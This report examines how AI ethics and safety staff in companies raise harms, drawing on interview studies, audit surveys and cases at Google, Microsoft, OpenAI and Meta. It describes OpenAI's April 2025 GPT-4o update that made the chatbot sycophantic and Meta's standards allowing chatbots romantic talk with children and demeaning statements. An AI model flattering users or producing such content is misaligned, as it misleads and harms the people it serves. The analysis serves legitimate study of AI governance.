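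Ethics staff who can't block a launch rely heavily on allies. One trust and safety worker told Ali and colleagues that he would ask around to find out who had the most influence on a product team, and make sure the right people attended when he presented his results. Another described taking care to remind engineers of a request without annoying them. Staff spent more time with teams that welcomed them and sometimes gave up on teams that did not. As a result, a company's most harmful products may get less scrutiny than those made by its most cooperative teams.

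Another tactic is adding fairness work to an existing procedure, such as the privacy review. For *Investigating Practices and Opportunities for Cross-functional Collaboration around AI Fairness in Industry Practice*, Deng, Yildirim and colleagues (2023) interviewed and held workshops with practitioners in various roles and companies. They found that staff also borrowed a company's existing language. They described "bridging", the often unrecognised work of helping different teams understand one another.

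The privacy review is a convenient but narrow place for ethics questions. It works well for harms that involve personal data, such as a model revealing someone's address. But a chatbot could encourage dependence without misusing any data, so a privacy reviewer might have no reason to ask about it. Berrick found that companies increasingly put their chief privacy officers in charge of AI too, although privacy teams are not usually equipped to do that work alone. Some companies compared their AI questions with existing questionnaires and removed duplicates, because answering the same question twice irritated product teams.

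Staff can also take a problem to someone more powerful. One person told Rakova and colleagues about collecting screenshots of a system's bad results and sending them to influential coworkers. Executives who cared about the issue sometimes pushed for a fix against product leaders' wishes. Lawyers were often the most effective allies. In an interview with Ahlawat and colleagues, a participant recommended using the legal department as an arbitrator, because one lawyer who says that a regulation requires something can overrule any number of unhappy executives.

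When nobody inside the company will act, staff may have to wait for a regulator or a scandal. Some tried to get colleagues to imagine a scandal before it happened by asking in meetings, "What if ProPublica found out about ...?" ProPublica is a news organisation known for its investigations. Rakova and colleagues found that disastrous media coverage was among the most common reasons for companies to act.

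A real crisis briefly gives ethics staff unusual power. Several people told Ahlawat and colleagues that they could change a model more forcefully than usual during elections, public unrest or a public relations emergency. During one such period, an engineer built a tool to distinguish between types of sensitive content, which led to a broader project that continued afterwards. A company can therefore keep using categories created during a crisis after it ends.

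A company that waits for a crisis may already know about the harm. Two people who worked on generative AI told Ahlawat and colleagues that their companies had already known about problems that dominated the news after a release, but hadn't made them a priority. Some delay can be reasonable, since staff can't predict every use of a new product and may learn more by watching people use it. Delay is much harder to justify when the company has already found the problem and only has to fix it.

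### How disagreements end

Many disagreements end in a compromise that leaves the disputed feature in place. In the clearest example from Ahlawat and colleagues, an ethics team reviewing a generative AI product before its release wanted to restrict certain sensitive inputs and outputs because people might misuse them. The product team refused because it saw allowing them as an exciting feature to sell. Eventually, the product team kept the feature but accepted the ethics team's more cautious advice about other parts of the system.

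Ethics and product staff settle other disagreements by agreeing which problems the team must solve before the launch and spreading the rest over later releases. This can be a sensible use of limited time, but Ahlawat and colleagues found that product teams were likely to put off ethics work repeatedly if it took a long time or did not appear in their official goals.

Product teams also like quick fixes. One company introduced a blocklist before public demonstrations of its main new products that broke other systems at the company. The applied scientist thought product teams would choose such a fix nine times out of ten if nobody from responsible AI was involved. Some product teams made ethics decisions without consulting the ethics team, and ethics staff sometimes had to rebuild the result.

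Berrick reports that risk managers who advise that a use of AI is very risky may meet resistance, and that leaders may ask them to focus on managing the risk instead. This ends the discussion of whether to go ahead. Metcalf and colleagues interviewed a man who had taken part in a negotiation over whether a potential client's project fitted the company's goals. He said the negotiation was never really about ethics and had more to do with "the mechanics and politics".

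Rakova and colleagues found that most companies had no settled way to resolve such tensions, so individuals acted on their own values and relied on personal contacts. They presented early results at a workshop during a machine learning conference, where 13 groups discussed an imaginary AI company. Several groups wanted people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, to be able to veto a system without being overruled.

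The workshop's proposal would let one person's definition of harm stop a product that everyone else thought safe. That would be a much stronger power than any that ethics staff described having. The participants already cared about responsible AI, and their proposal shows what they thought was missing but not whether it would work.

None of these studies counts how often each outcome occurs. People probably remember lost or unusual arguments better than routine meetings where a product team agreed to a change.

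### Which harms get a hearing

Companies take a harm more seriously when someone can describe it as a legal risk, a product fault or a likely scandal. Ahlawat and colleagues found whole teams working on model documentation or on fairness in ad delivery because of existing or expected laws. Staff could also make a good commercial case against false or toxic output from language models, since customers don't want it. A product manager pointed out that racial bias in how a platform pays its creators would damage the creators' trust and the platform's growth.

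Staff find it much harder to get action on a harm that is legal and profitable. A product manager who worked on fairness said that when there is no legal risk soon and a fix would seriously hurt the product, "there's just virtually no way to get that work on the road today." Ahlawat and colleagues cite eight participants for the broader point that issues outside the accepted frames are unlikely to get action unless a crisis happens to involve them.

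These accounts support the prediction that an employer's control keeps profitable harms off the list or gives them little weight. But they come from a few people at eight companies in 2023. They are also more about whether companies act on harms than whether they recognize them, and a company can list a harm without doing anything about it.

Harms to small groups also get less priority, because staff often justify a project by the number of users it will help. A serious problem for a few people can then look less important than a minor one for millions. One engineer wanted to promote better local content to encourage civic participation, but the product team objected that there was too little of it to improve the team's main metrics.

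Legal compliance can also displace other work. One participant's team worked on transparency and on explaining the company's systems until its goals shifted towards compliance. The participant thought the team was now doing the right thing for the company and its regulators, but not for the people who would use the products.

A measure that protects the company from one harm can create another. Blocking terms for certain identities can reduce the risk of offensive output, but people with those identities may then disappear from what the model produces. The applied scientist described this to Ahlawat and colleagues as a harm of erasure. At another company, leaders wanted to reduce all civic and political content to make the platform more entertaining. An integrity team argued for distinguishing between kinds of content, because some of it was valuable to society.

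Many ethics staff hoped that regulation would widen the range of harms they could work on by giving them clearer standards and a stronger argument, especially if the rules came with fines. But some told Ali and colleagues that a uniform rule could make matters worse, for instance by requiring every platform to collect demographic information about its users.

### Testing from a list in China

When a government supplies the categories of harm, staff have less to argue about and less freedom to look for other harms. An outside expert told Ren and colleagues about testing a chatbot that the Chinese government was developing. He received a list of four to five thousand sensitive keywords, compiled by government agencies and by firms that monitor the internet and public opinion. He then wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would produce any of the keywords.

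A tester at a social media company worked in a similar way on a system that wrote comments under users' posts. Four people divided a list of keywords among themselves and discussed only those words. This method is consistent and easy to check, but it would miss a harmful comment that contained none of the listed words.

Regulation also gave some companies a reason to do just enough. An engineer at an online shopping company said the company did not want to be the least compliant in AI safety, but would aim to be "the second least". The engineer reasoned that regulators were unlikely to single the company out, and that being the safest would mean a worse experience for customers.

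Some staff took a broader view of harm than the rules required. A product manager for an educational system for schoolchildren preferred to call content "not good" rather than "harmful", so that testers would also look for material that was merely misleading. A company testing a therapy chatbot arranged for human counsellors to help any test users who showed signs of distress.

As in the American studies, the timing of the work limited what people could challenge. Eleven participants said red teaming began after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes came just before release. An outside tester recalled that by the fifth day of one exercise his boss was hinting that the testers should "let the blue team win" (the blue team is the staff who defend the system). Testers on a weather prediction product found they could pause the sensors connected to its AI system, and furious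 managers told them to stop the attacks.

The defenders often outnumbered the testers, too. In one government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers. Defenders who know the listed risks in advance can prepare for them. One manager told testers to use their imaginations because engineers would already have fixed any published method of attack. If the manager was wrong, a known weakness could have gone untested.

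Ren and colleagues interviewed only 17 people, and more than half of them had less than a year of red-teaming experience. The sample included university researchers as well as company staff, and some of the disputes were about security flaws rather than harmful content. The study is more useful for showing how a list can narrow a tester's work than for judging how most Chinese companies behave.

### The personal cost of objecting

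When a company has no clear procedure for raising a harm, the person who raises it takes the risk. A former employee of a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that arguing loudly for more caution was risky because it was outside the process and meant appealing to leadership. The trust and safety worker had started the AI ethics programme at his previous company and left because he feared having to become a whistleblower. He would be the one to see any serious problem that emerged around a launch, and he had no protection.

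Many participants thought speaking up was riskier for people from marginalised groups, who were also more likely to feel they had to do it. Several mentioned Timnit Gebru, a Black computer scientist whose departure from Google was widely reported. If people who have experienced discrimination are more likely to notice it in a product, a company that makes it risky for them to object will probably hear about fewer of its failures.

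The least pleasant work can also fall on people with little power to refuse it. A woman who tested AI-generated pornography in China told Ren and colleagues that men had done most of this work at her company. After some of them complained or left, managers gradually gave it to women. Testers generally received no formal psychological support and relied on one another.

Rakova and colleagues noticed that some interviewees' voices changed when they talked about ethical tensions and accountability. Some interviewees had left their organisations by October 2020, less than a year after the interviews. Several participants in the study by Ahlawat and colleagues were laid off, either before the study began or after their interviews. At one company, a senior full-time ethics employee lost their job, and the company informally asked a volunteer to carry on some of the work.

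## What surveys, counts and controlled tests measure

Researchers can learn from interviews how ethics staff lose an argument, but not how often this happens. Surveys and counts should be better for measuring frequency, though several published figures don't measure what they seem to.

### How often organisations ignore advice

For *Who Audits the Auditors?* (2022), Costanza-Chock and colleagues surveyed people who check AI systems against a set of criteria and report what they find. Of these auditors, 80% had recommended changes that nobody implemented.

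The survey was open for about five weeks in autumn 2021. The researchers first invited 438 people at 189 organisations with some connection to auditing. They later posted the link on social media and in the newsletter of the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against bias in AI. These posts brought in 95 of the 152 replies. Only 56 respondents had worked on an audit, and 12 of those said they had done so in-house. Some had audited systems for hiring, insurance or local government. The 80% figure therefore does not describe ethics offices in AI companies, and it predates ChatGPT.

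The 80% figure also counts people rather than recommendations, so it includes both an auditor whose client adopted forty-nine of fifty recommendations and one whose client ignored them all. Most accountants and fire inspectors have probably also had some of their advice rejected. The figure also doesn't show whether the rejected advice was good.

The answers about power are more useful. Of 43 auditors, 28 (65%) said they had no commitment from the organisation to fix problems within a set time, and 23 (53%) said they could not require changes before a system went into use. This fits the interview evidence that ethics staff can often identify a harm but not block a launch.

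In-house auditors had one clear advantage in that none reported lacking access to data or to the technical parts of a system, compared with 58% of contract auditors and 50% of independent ones. This supports the argument for studying harm inside the company, although the groups had only 12, 16 and 11 members.

Some organisations avoid unwelcome advice by not asking for it. Auditors ranked cost and organisations' unwillingness to be audited as their two biggest obstacles. Liz O'Sullivan, then chief executive of the audit firm Parity, told Costanza-Chock and colleagues that many legal teams felt safer not knowing how much their models discriminated. A company that never commissions an audit can't reject its recommendations, so the 80% figure leaves out the companies that refuse advice most firmly.

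Public data often leave out the successes of internal reviews because companies seldom publish the results of in-house audits. Amazon abandoned a hiring algorithm after an internal review found that it discriminated against women. The case made headlines in 2018, but outsiders can't tell how unusual it was.

### Whether ethics tools change anything

A company can also try to change decisions by giving its staff a tool, such as a checklist, a documentation template or software that tests a model for bias. Berman, Goyal and Madaio examined how people evaluate such tools in *A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (2024). They found 243 candidates, excluded 98 that were unavailable, too abstract or otherwise unsuitable, and chose 27 of the rest to cover a range of types and makers. They then read 37 publications about those 27.

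Most of the evaluations tested usability, meaning how easily people can use the tool. Only four publications directly discussed effectiveness, meaning whether using the tool causes the change its makers want. Two of the four reported early results for workshop guides, one of them from a classroom.

In a typical evaluation, one person works alone with the tool on a public dataset, such as American census data from 1994. One study told participants to imagine that they made the decisions for their team. Such tests can show that an engineer understands a fairness chart, but not what happens when the chart reveals a problem a week before launch and the engineer's manager doesn't want to hear about it.

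Ease of use can even work against a tool's purpose. Many of these tools are meant to make engineers stop and question how they usually work, but their makers often judge them by how smoothly they fit into that work. If nobody minds filling in a checklist, it may be because the checklist never requires anything difficult.

Berman and colleagues suggest learning from education research, where governments have long wanted proof that a new curriculum works before they pay for it. An AI company could, for example, give a tool to a random half of its product teams and compare how many launches each half changed. The trial would be messy, because software and working methods change quickly and colleagues on different teams talk. But a large company has enough teams to try it. Some may already have run a trial that the review missed, because the review covered only public documents and did not aim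 for a representative sample.

### Which harms developers write down

Developers who share a model on Hugging Face can attach a model card, a document that describes the model and its limitations. For *The AI Model Risk Catalog* (2025), Rao, Šćepanović and colleagues collected 461,181 of these cards in July 2024 to see which risks developers name. Only 64,116 cards had a section on risks, and about 85% of those sections had no real content, usually because the developer had left the standard template unchanged. The remaining 9,668 cards contained 37,401 mentions of risks.

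Rao and colleagues compared these mentions with researchers' views and with actual harms. For researchers' views, they used an earlier version of the AI Risk Repository, which held 967 risks. For actual harms, they used the AI Incident Database, a public collection of cases in which AI systems failed or hurt someone. Contributors submit news reports, and volunteer editors review them and group them into incidents. The database had 869 incidents by January 2025.

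A language model, GPT-4o, sorted the developers' risks and the incidents into the repository's seven areas. It classified each item three times, and the researchers kept an answer only if it appeared at least twice. On a sample of 50 developer risks, the model's labels matched human labels 84% of the time.

Developers wrote mostly about discrimination and toxic content (44% of mentions) and about technical failures and limitations (37%). Those areas also made up just over half of the recorded incidents, at 27% and 24%, so the developers' concerns were reasonable. Among the other five areas, the widest gap between developers and incidents was in malicious use:

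| Area | Developers | Researchers | Incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious use | 4% | 17% | 22% |
| Misinformation | 10% | 6% | 13% |
| Privacy and security | 3% | 12% | 8% |
| Social, economic and environmental harm | Under 2% | 18% | 4% |
| Overreliance and loss of human agency | Under 1% | 7% | 2% |

Fraud, scams and targeted manipulation alone accounted for 15% of incidents. Rao and colleagues conclude that both developers and researchers overlook harms that depend on how people behave.

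That is a fair criticism of model cards, but it doesn't apply to the lists that AI companies enforce. Many of the cards come from individuals, and every company policy in the AIR 2024 comparison covered crime. Percentages also measure emphasis, not coverage. A list that mentions fraud only once still includes it, and a company could devote most of its list to types of bias while testing thoroughly for scams.

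The incident figures have their own bias because they depend on what journalists report. A deepfake scam has a victim, a date and a sum of money to report, but someone's growing dependence on a chatbot has no obvious date and may never reach a newspaper, so the 2% for overreliance is probably too low. Rao and colleagues make a similar point about slow harms and describe researchers' attention to them as forward-thinking. They may be right, but the same argument could justify listing almost any risk that nobody has yet observed.

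### Harms that arise when people use AI

In *Beyond Templates*, a short research proposal, De Miguel Velazquez (2025) writes that 69% of real-world AI harms occur when people interact with AI, but under 10% of safety evaluations cover such interactions. The two figures come from different studies.

The 69% comes from an earlier analysis of the AI Incident Database by De Miguel Velazquez and three colleagues, two of whom also worked on the model card study. The analysis distinguishes three layers at which harm can arise, following *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023). For false medical advice, a capability test would check whether a model produces it, a human interaction test would check whether people believe it and act on it, and a systemic test might look for effects on public health.

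The incidents look like problems of human use when sorted by layer, but more than half look like bias or technical failure when sorted by type of harm, as in the model card study. Both can be true, because a biased output may cause harm only when someone relies on it.

The figure of under 10% is weaker. De Miguel Velazquez gives it for 2024 but credits it to *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, which came out in October 2023. The figure can't cover tests that companies introduced later, such as OpenAI's test for emotional reliance. That test would also be hard to classify, because it concerns a harm that develops through use but grades only the model's replies.

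Comparing the two percentages also makes the gap look more exact than it is. One evaluation can cover thousands of possible incidents, so the shares need not match. The underlying concern is still sound. De Miguel Velazquez cites research on language models that score almost perfectly on medical questions but are less accurate when people consult them.

*Measuring What Matters* (2025) reviewed nearly 800 measures from computing research, covering 11 ethical principles. Most dealt with fairness, transparency, privacy or trust, and most examined the model or its output. Many were disconnected from where people experience harm. Many also lacked guidance on setting a meaningful threshold, which helps explain why ethics staff struggled to give engineers a pass mark.

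Tests that do include users could still miss many victims. Li and colleagues (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI*, studied 499 publicly reported incidents and found that most harmed people who had not used the system, such as people shown in fake videos. They also found that malicious use was common, which the earlier analysis of AI incidents in general did not. They warn that their incidents are probably not representative. The harms a company seems to be missing depend a good deal on which collection of incidents one uses for comparison.

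The auditor survey gives more direct evidence of omission because auditors reported what they check. Age, race or ethnicity, and sex were the only protected characteristics that more than half of them said they considered, and the law often protects all three. Alex Vaughan, chief science officer of the hiring software company pymetrics, said that clients had no legal duty to check for effects on very small groups and that small samples made such checks difficult. Whose harm gets measured here seems to have depended on legal categories and sample size.

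### Who judges harm, and by what definition

People can also disagree about whether a particular case is harmful. Even the clinicians who rated replies for OpenAI often disagreed.

Chance and Chang (2026), in *Policy Over Purpose*, studied an especially difficult case: slurs that members of the targeted group have reclaimed and use with pride or affection. They took 300 social media posts, 100 for each of three slurs, which target Black people, gay people and women respectively. At least five members of the relevant community had labelled each post. The majority label was "reclaimed" for about 59% of the posts and "derogatory" for the rest.

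Chance and Chang ran the posts through four systems built for moderation and four general-purpose language models. They measured agreement with the community's majority label using Cohen's kappa, which corrects for lucky guesses:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) ÷ (1 − agreement expected by chance)

A score of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Across all the posts, the systems scored between −0.10 and 0.30. For the slur against Black people, nearly every score was negative, and the highest was 0.04.

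Some systems also departed from their own written definitions. Meta's Llama Guard 3 uses the MLCommons list of hazards, which defines hate as content that demeans or dehumanises people for characteristics such as race. Chance and Chang argue that a faithful reading of this definition excludes reclaimed slurs. Yet the model classed the large majority of the posts it flagged as hate, whether the community had called them reclaimed or derogatory. This is a form of decoupling between policy and practice within a single piece of software.

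WildGuard, from the Allen Institute for AI, flagged every reclaimed post and nearly all the derogatory ones. A platform using it to count hateful posts in this sample would report about 290, while the community majority would count about 120. Its developers built WildGuard mainly to screen conversations with chatbots, not social media posts.

Chance and Chang then tested whether a better definition would help by adding explanations of reclaimed and derogatory use to the instructions of the systems that accept them. Four systems improved and two got worse. For ShieldGemma, a Google model, they added a statement that reclaimed language does not break the rules. Its F1 score, which combines the share of reclaimed posts a system finds with the share of its "reclaimed" labels that are correct, rose from 0.45 to 0.64.

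The gain may have come more from leniency than from an improved ability to tell reclaimed posts from derogatory ones. Chance and Chang think that ability did not improve. After the change, ShieldGemma's estimated probability of a violation fell by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed posts, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones, so it became more likely to miss real abuse. The larger fall for reclaimed posts suggests that the definition may have helped a little. A small addition to the policy changed the amount of harm measured in the same posts. Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard could not be corrected in a comparable way.

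The experiment may make the systems look worse than they are. The human raters were told to suppose that the author belonged to the targeted group, but the language models were told this only in the extended instructions, not the basic ones. This difference could account for some of the disagreement and some of the later improvement. The study is also small and covers only English. It has no comparison group of raters from outside the communities, so it can't show how much a rater's background changes the result.

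The majority vote hides disagreement among the raters. Suppose three of five raters label a post reclaimed and two label it derogatory. The post is harmless under a majority rule, but it would be harmful if the company counted any post to which two raters objected. Whoever chooses the rule can therefore raise or lower the company's harm figures without changing the definition, the raters or the posts.

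### Measuring industry influence

Capture is harder to measure than disagreement, because influence leaves few direct traces. One approach is to count how often AI ethics research depends on companies. Of the 27 tools that Berman and colleagues studied, industry had created 15, academics six and civil society groups three, and the other three came from a mix. In four of the 37 publications in their sample, the evaluators recruited participants only from the large technology company where they worked.

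Figures like these show dependence, which doesn't prove influence. Berman, Goyal and Madaio worked for an industry research institution and still published a critical account of how the industry evaluates its tools. DeepMind's staff listed the risks of chatbots in 2021, before their parent company had much of a chatbot business to protect, so it is harder to tell whether they were independent.

Money may also affect the questions researchers ask more than the answers they give. A researcher with company funding could honestly report that a checklist is easy to use and never ask whether it has stopped a launch. To detect this effect, someone would have to compare the topics that funded and independent researchers choose, preferably before and after the funding begins. The percentage of researchers with industry funding doesn't show whether the funding changed their choice of topics.

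The number of papers a company publishes about harm is not conclusive either. A company that publishes few might be neglecting the subject, or its staff might be writing confidential reports instead. Costanza-Chock and colleagues described in-house audits as common at large technology companies by 2022, though few of the results became public. A company could also publish many papers without changing its launches.

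Restrictions on disclosure are better evidence of control, because they limit what a reviewer may say. Costanza-Chock and colleagues asked 43 auditors for a link to their audit process. Seven supplied documentation, and four supplied results. Most auditors supported some disclosure in principle, but several said agreements with clients prevented it. Half of the independent auditors always disclosed their results, while 30% of in-house auditors and contractors disclosed theirs half the time or less.

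Readers can't be sure how strict or independent an audit was just from whether it was published. Pymetrics paid outside academics to audit its hiring software, and they published their methods and results. Several pymetrics employees were co-authors, and other researchers objected in an open letter when the company marketed the work as a third-party audit. But the academics had examined the company's code and tested its software on deliberately biased data, which would have been much harder without a contract.

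## Five disputes over whether something counted as harm

Surveys and tests can't show how a company reached a particular decision. In five cases, enough documents, statements and news reports are public to follow an argument about harm from the first objection to the outcome. These cases are not representative, because disputes usually become public when they go badly or when a company likes the result enough to announce it. Journalists rarely report on cases where a researcher proposes a category of harm and everyone agrees.

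### Google and the dangers of language models, 2020–2021

In autumn 2020 Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell, who jointly led Google's Ethical AI team, were working with colleagues and university researchers on a paper about large language models. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) argued that training ever larger models used a lot of energy, that readers would mistake fluent sentences for understanding, and that text collected from the web over-represented people who already had the most influence. One early model, for example, had learned from pages that Reddit users linked to, and about two thirds of Reddit's American users were men. Filtering the text could make this over-representation worse. One common filter discarded any page containing any of about 400 words, most of them related to sex, and probably removed a lot of writing by gay and transgender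 people.

"On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots" dealt with possible harms from language models, which Google already used in its main product, its search engine. Gebru and Mitchell could argue that the technology might cause these harms, but managers decided whether Google employees could publish that argument.

Google had recently tightened its publication rules. According to Reuters' *Google told its scientists to 'strike a positive tone' in AI research* (2020), the company had introduced a "sensitive topics" review, asking researchers to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before they took up subjects such as facial analysis or categories of race and gender. Other sensitive topics included China, the oil industry, self-driving vehicles and bias in Google's own services. Three employees told Reuters that the policy had started in June 2020. Google explained internally that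 "seemingly inoffensive projects" increasingly raised ethical, reputational, regulatory or legal issues.

In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to cast its technology in a negative light. A senior manager reviewing a study on content recommendation told its authors to "take great care to strike a positive tone", but added that this did not mean hiding from the real challenges. Google declined to comment on the report. When review begins before the research, it can prevent a harm from being counted before anyone has evidence for it, and outsiders will never know which studies the researchers decided not to begin.

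It is not publicly known whether the language-model paper went through this review. Managers told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google employees' names. She asked who had criticised it and why, and said that if Google would not meet her conditions she would arrange a date to leave. In early December Google ended her employment with immediate effect. The company said it had accepted her resignation, while Gebru said it had fired her. TechRadar wrote in *Google tells its scientists to be more positive about AI* that Google had "allegedly" fired her.

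Jeff Dean, then head of Google's research division, told staff that the authors had sought approval only a day before their deadline and that the paper ignored recent work on making models more efficient and less biased. Colleagues who supported Gebru replied that Google often approved papers at equally short notice. Dean's point about efficiency had some substance. In 2021 he and other Google engineers published calculations that put the emissions from one training run mentioned in the paper far below the earlier estimate. But authors can usually add missing research during peer review, so the omissions seem a weak reason to withdraw a paper.

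Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, saying she had broken its code of conduct and security policies by moving confidential documents and other employees' private data out of its systems. Mitchell said she had tried to raise concerns about race and gender inequity at Google and about Gebru's dismissal. That month Google reorganised the team and told staff it would change how it reviewed research and handled sensitive departures.

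The paper came out in March 2021. Over the same months, researchers at DeepMind, which shared a parent company with Google, were compiling their taxonomy of 21 risks. It included discrimination, excessive trust in human-like systems and environmental damage, all close to the concerns in the disputed paper. The parent company evidently didn't forbid its researchers to name these harms. The disagreement seems to have been more about how critical Google's staff could be, and who had the right to check them, than about whether the categories were legitimate.

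### Microsoft and reading emotions from faces, 2022

Microsoft's Face service let software developers submit a photograph and receive estimates of a person's age, gender and emotional state. *Microsoft Plans to Eliminate Face Analysis Tools in Push for ‘Responsible A.I.’* (Hill, 2022) reported that activists and academics had warned for years that such software could be biased, unreliable or invasive.

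The objection to inferring emotions was partly that the feature might not be able to do it. If facial expressions don't reliably reveal how people feel, an employer who used the feature to judge job applicants' enthusiasm could reject someone because of a score that meant little, even if the software recognised every smile. The company couldn't fix that problem by collecting a more diverse set of photographs.

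Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, gave similar reasons when she announced the company's decision in June 2022. In a passage that Canal Meio reproduces, she wrote that experts inside and outside Microsoft had pointed to the lack of scientific consensus on the definition of "emotions", the difficulty of applying such inferences across regions and groups of people, and heightened privacy concerns.

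Crampton's office could also cite a written rule. Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard requires a system to be fit for its purpose, so a product team has to consider whether its system is a valid solution to the problem. With such a rule, an ethics office doesn't have to persuade each product manager that validity matters. Microsoft said in a statement quoted in Sixteen:Nine's *Microsoft’s Azure Face AI Platform Phasing Out Emotion, Identity Measurements* that the requirement helped it check validity at the start, and that its Sensitive Uses process provided guidance on high-impact cases. Microsoft did not say who made the final decision or whether the product team resisted.

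Microsoft stopped offering the disputed features to new customers that month and gave existing customers until 30 June 2023 to stop using them. Microsoft's *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for Facial Recognition* lists them as predictions of emotion, gender, age, smile, facial hair, hair and makeup. Microsoft kept selling facial recognition, which checks or discovers who someone is, but required new customers to apply for access and gave existing ones a year to get approval for their intended use. The remedies differed partly because Microsoft's objection to emotion recognition applied to nearly any customer, while the danger of facial recognition depended more on what a customer did with it.

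The retirement was narrower than some headlines suggested. Emotional AI Lab's *Statement about Microsoft's new "Responsible AI Standard"* pointed out that the retirement applied only to the Azure Face services. It argued that Microsoft's promise to "carefully analyze" other systems that infer emotions was much weaker than a promise to stop offering them.

Microsoft also kept emotion recognition in Seeing AI, an app that describes a blind user's surroundings. This exception makes sense if the harm depends on how people use the result, since using it to learn that a friend looks happy is very different from using it to reject a job applicant. The exception is harder to reconcile with the doubts about the science, because the guesses would be just as unreliable for blind people. Microsoft may have thought the benefit to them justified the risk of error.

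Of the five cases, this is the clearest example of an internal review leading a company to remove a feature it was already selling. But outside critics had made the same argument for years before Microsoft acted, and the amount of revenue it gave up is not public. The ethics office may have changed the decision, or it may have given Microsoft a procedure for dropping a product that had become embarrassing and earned little.

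### OpenAI and the flattering chatbot, 2025

Before April 2025, OpenAI's Model Spec, the document that describes how its models should behave, explicitly discouraged sycophancy. Staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but the company's release process did not include a test for it. Decoupling theory predicts this gap between policy and practice for harms that are hard to measure.

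The update made several changes to how the model was trained. Developers train a chatbot partly by scoring its replies with several reward signals and adjusting the model to favor replies that score well. OpenAI added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and later concluded that the combined changes had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

An invented example shows how this can happen. Suppose a candid reply scores 0.9 for quality and 0.5 for user approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. The developers combine the two scores as a weighted average:

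| Weighting (invented example) | Candid reply | Flattering reply |
|---|---|---|
| 80% quality, 20% approval | 0.82 | 0.66 |
| 50% quality, 50% approval | 0.70 | 0.75 |

Training favours candour under the first weighting and flattery under the second, although neither reply has changed and nobody has decided that flattery is good.

The expert testers who felt the model was slightly off didn't describe the problem as sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. OpenAI was therefore weighing good scores against an impression that nobody had yet defined. It has not said which executive or committee decided to launch.

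OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see the model was not behaving as expected. Late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

Commentators agreed on the basic facts but disagreed about how bad the decision was. Willison thought the biggest mistake was letting automated tests and user trials overrule the experts. Interconnects, a newsletter about AI research, was more sympathetic, noting that odd models are common during development, that a release may involve hundreds of signals, and that relying on a feeling seems risky. Both points are reasonable. A company that stopped for every vague doubt would release very little, but there is little point in asking experts for their judgement if only quantitative results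 can delay a launch.

Staff also emphasised different causes. In statements collected in Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief*, the model designer Aidan McLaughlin said the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. Joanne Jang, then head of model behaviour, said the company had not built in enough nuance when it used people's feedback. OpenAI's fuller account focused on training. These explanations are compatible, but all come from the company, and no outsider has published the internal test results.

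Besides promising to let behavioural problems block a launch, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and planned to let some volunteers try certain models earlier. It admitted that it had not announced the April update properly because it expected the change to be subtle. When it released GPT-5 that August, its safety report included results from a sycophancy test.

OpenAI's researchers were already studying emotional reliance, but it took longer to become a standard test. In May, the company said people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. In August, the parents of a 16-year-old who had died by suicide sued the company. Axios' *OpenAI to safeguard ChatGPT for teens and people in crisis* (2025) reported the lawsuit and OpenAI's promise to add new protections by the end of the year. OpenAI announced the standard test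 in October.

The research came first, but the test followed only after a public failure, a lawsuit and a lot of press attention. That order makes it hard to argue that the research alone would have been enough. It doesn't prove that publicity caused the change, because OpenAI may have needed those months to develop a definition that clinicians could use. Legal pressure continued, and CNA's *OpenAI introduces 'ChatGPT for Teens' amid legal pressure* (2026) describes a separate version with stronger safeguards and monitoring that the company launched the following August.

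### Meta's chatbot standards, 2025–2026

Child safety staff at Meta objected to some romantic uses of its chatbots well before the public heard about them. According to Storyboard18's *Mark Zuckerberg overruled safety teams on teen access to sexualized AI chatbots*, court records include a January 2024 message from Ravi Sinha, the head of child safety policy. Sinha wrote that it was not "advisable or defensible" to create or market romantic AI characters for adults if the characters represented minors. Antigone Davis, the company's global head of safety, supported blocking adults from creating such characters.

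Meta's formal definitions were in "GenAI: Content Risk Standards", the leaked document that its legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had reportedly approved. The document set out what staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when building and training chatbots. It allowed romantic conversation with children but prohibited more explicit sexual descriptions of children under 13.

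The document defined harm largely through examples marked acceptable or unacceptable. Examples are practical for contractors who have to judge thousands of replies, but one badly chosen example can override a sensible general rule. Global News reported that the standards prohibited hate speech but made an exception that let a chatbot write statements demeaning people based on protected characteristics, including an argument that one race was less intelligent than another. A chatbot could also write a false story about a living person if it added a disclaimer.

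Evelyn Douek, a law professor at Stanford, told Reuters that a platform letting users post troubling material is different from a company's own system producing it. Rules designed for social media may therefore be a poor starting point for a chatbot.

Meta spokesman Andy Stone called the passages about children an error and acknowledged that the company had enforced its rules inconsistently. Engadget's *Mark Zuckerberg was initially opposed to parental controls for AI chatbots* reports that a representative also called the offending passages hypotheticals rather than policy. But staff were supposed to use the examples to decide what a chatbot could do, so if they followed the document, the hypotheticals served as policy.

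PPC Land reported that Senator Josh Hawley opened an investigation on 15 August 2025, soon after the story appeared. In a letter to Meta, Senator Markey's office pointed out that the company had used the standards internally and had revised them only after Reuters exposed them. Meta then introduced what its spokeswoman Stephanie Otway called "interim changes". The Decoder (2025) reported that these restricted teenagers to characters focused on education and creativity and stopped chatbots from discussing self-harm or romance with them. Otway admitted that the earlier guidelines had been inadequate.

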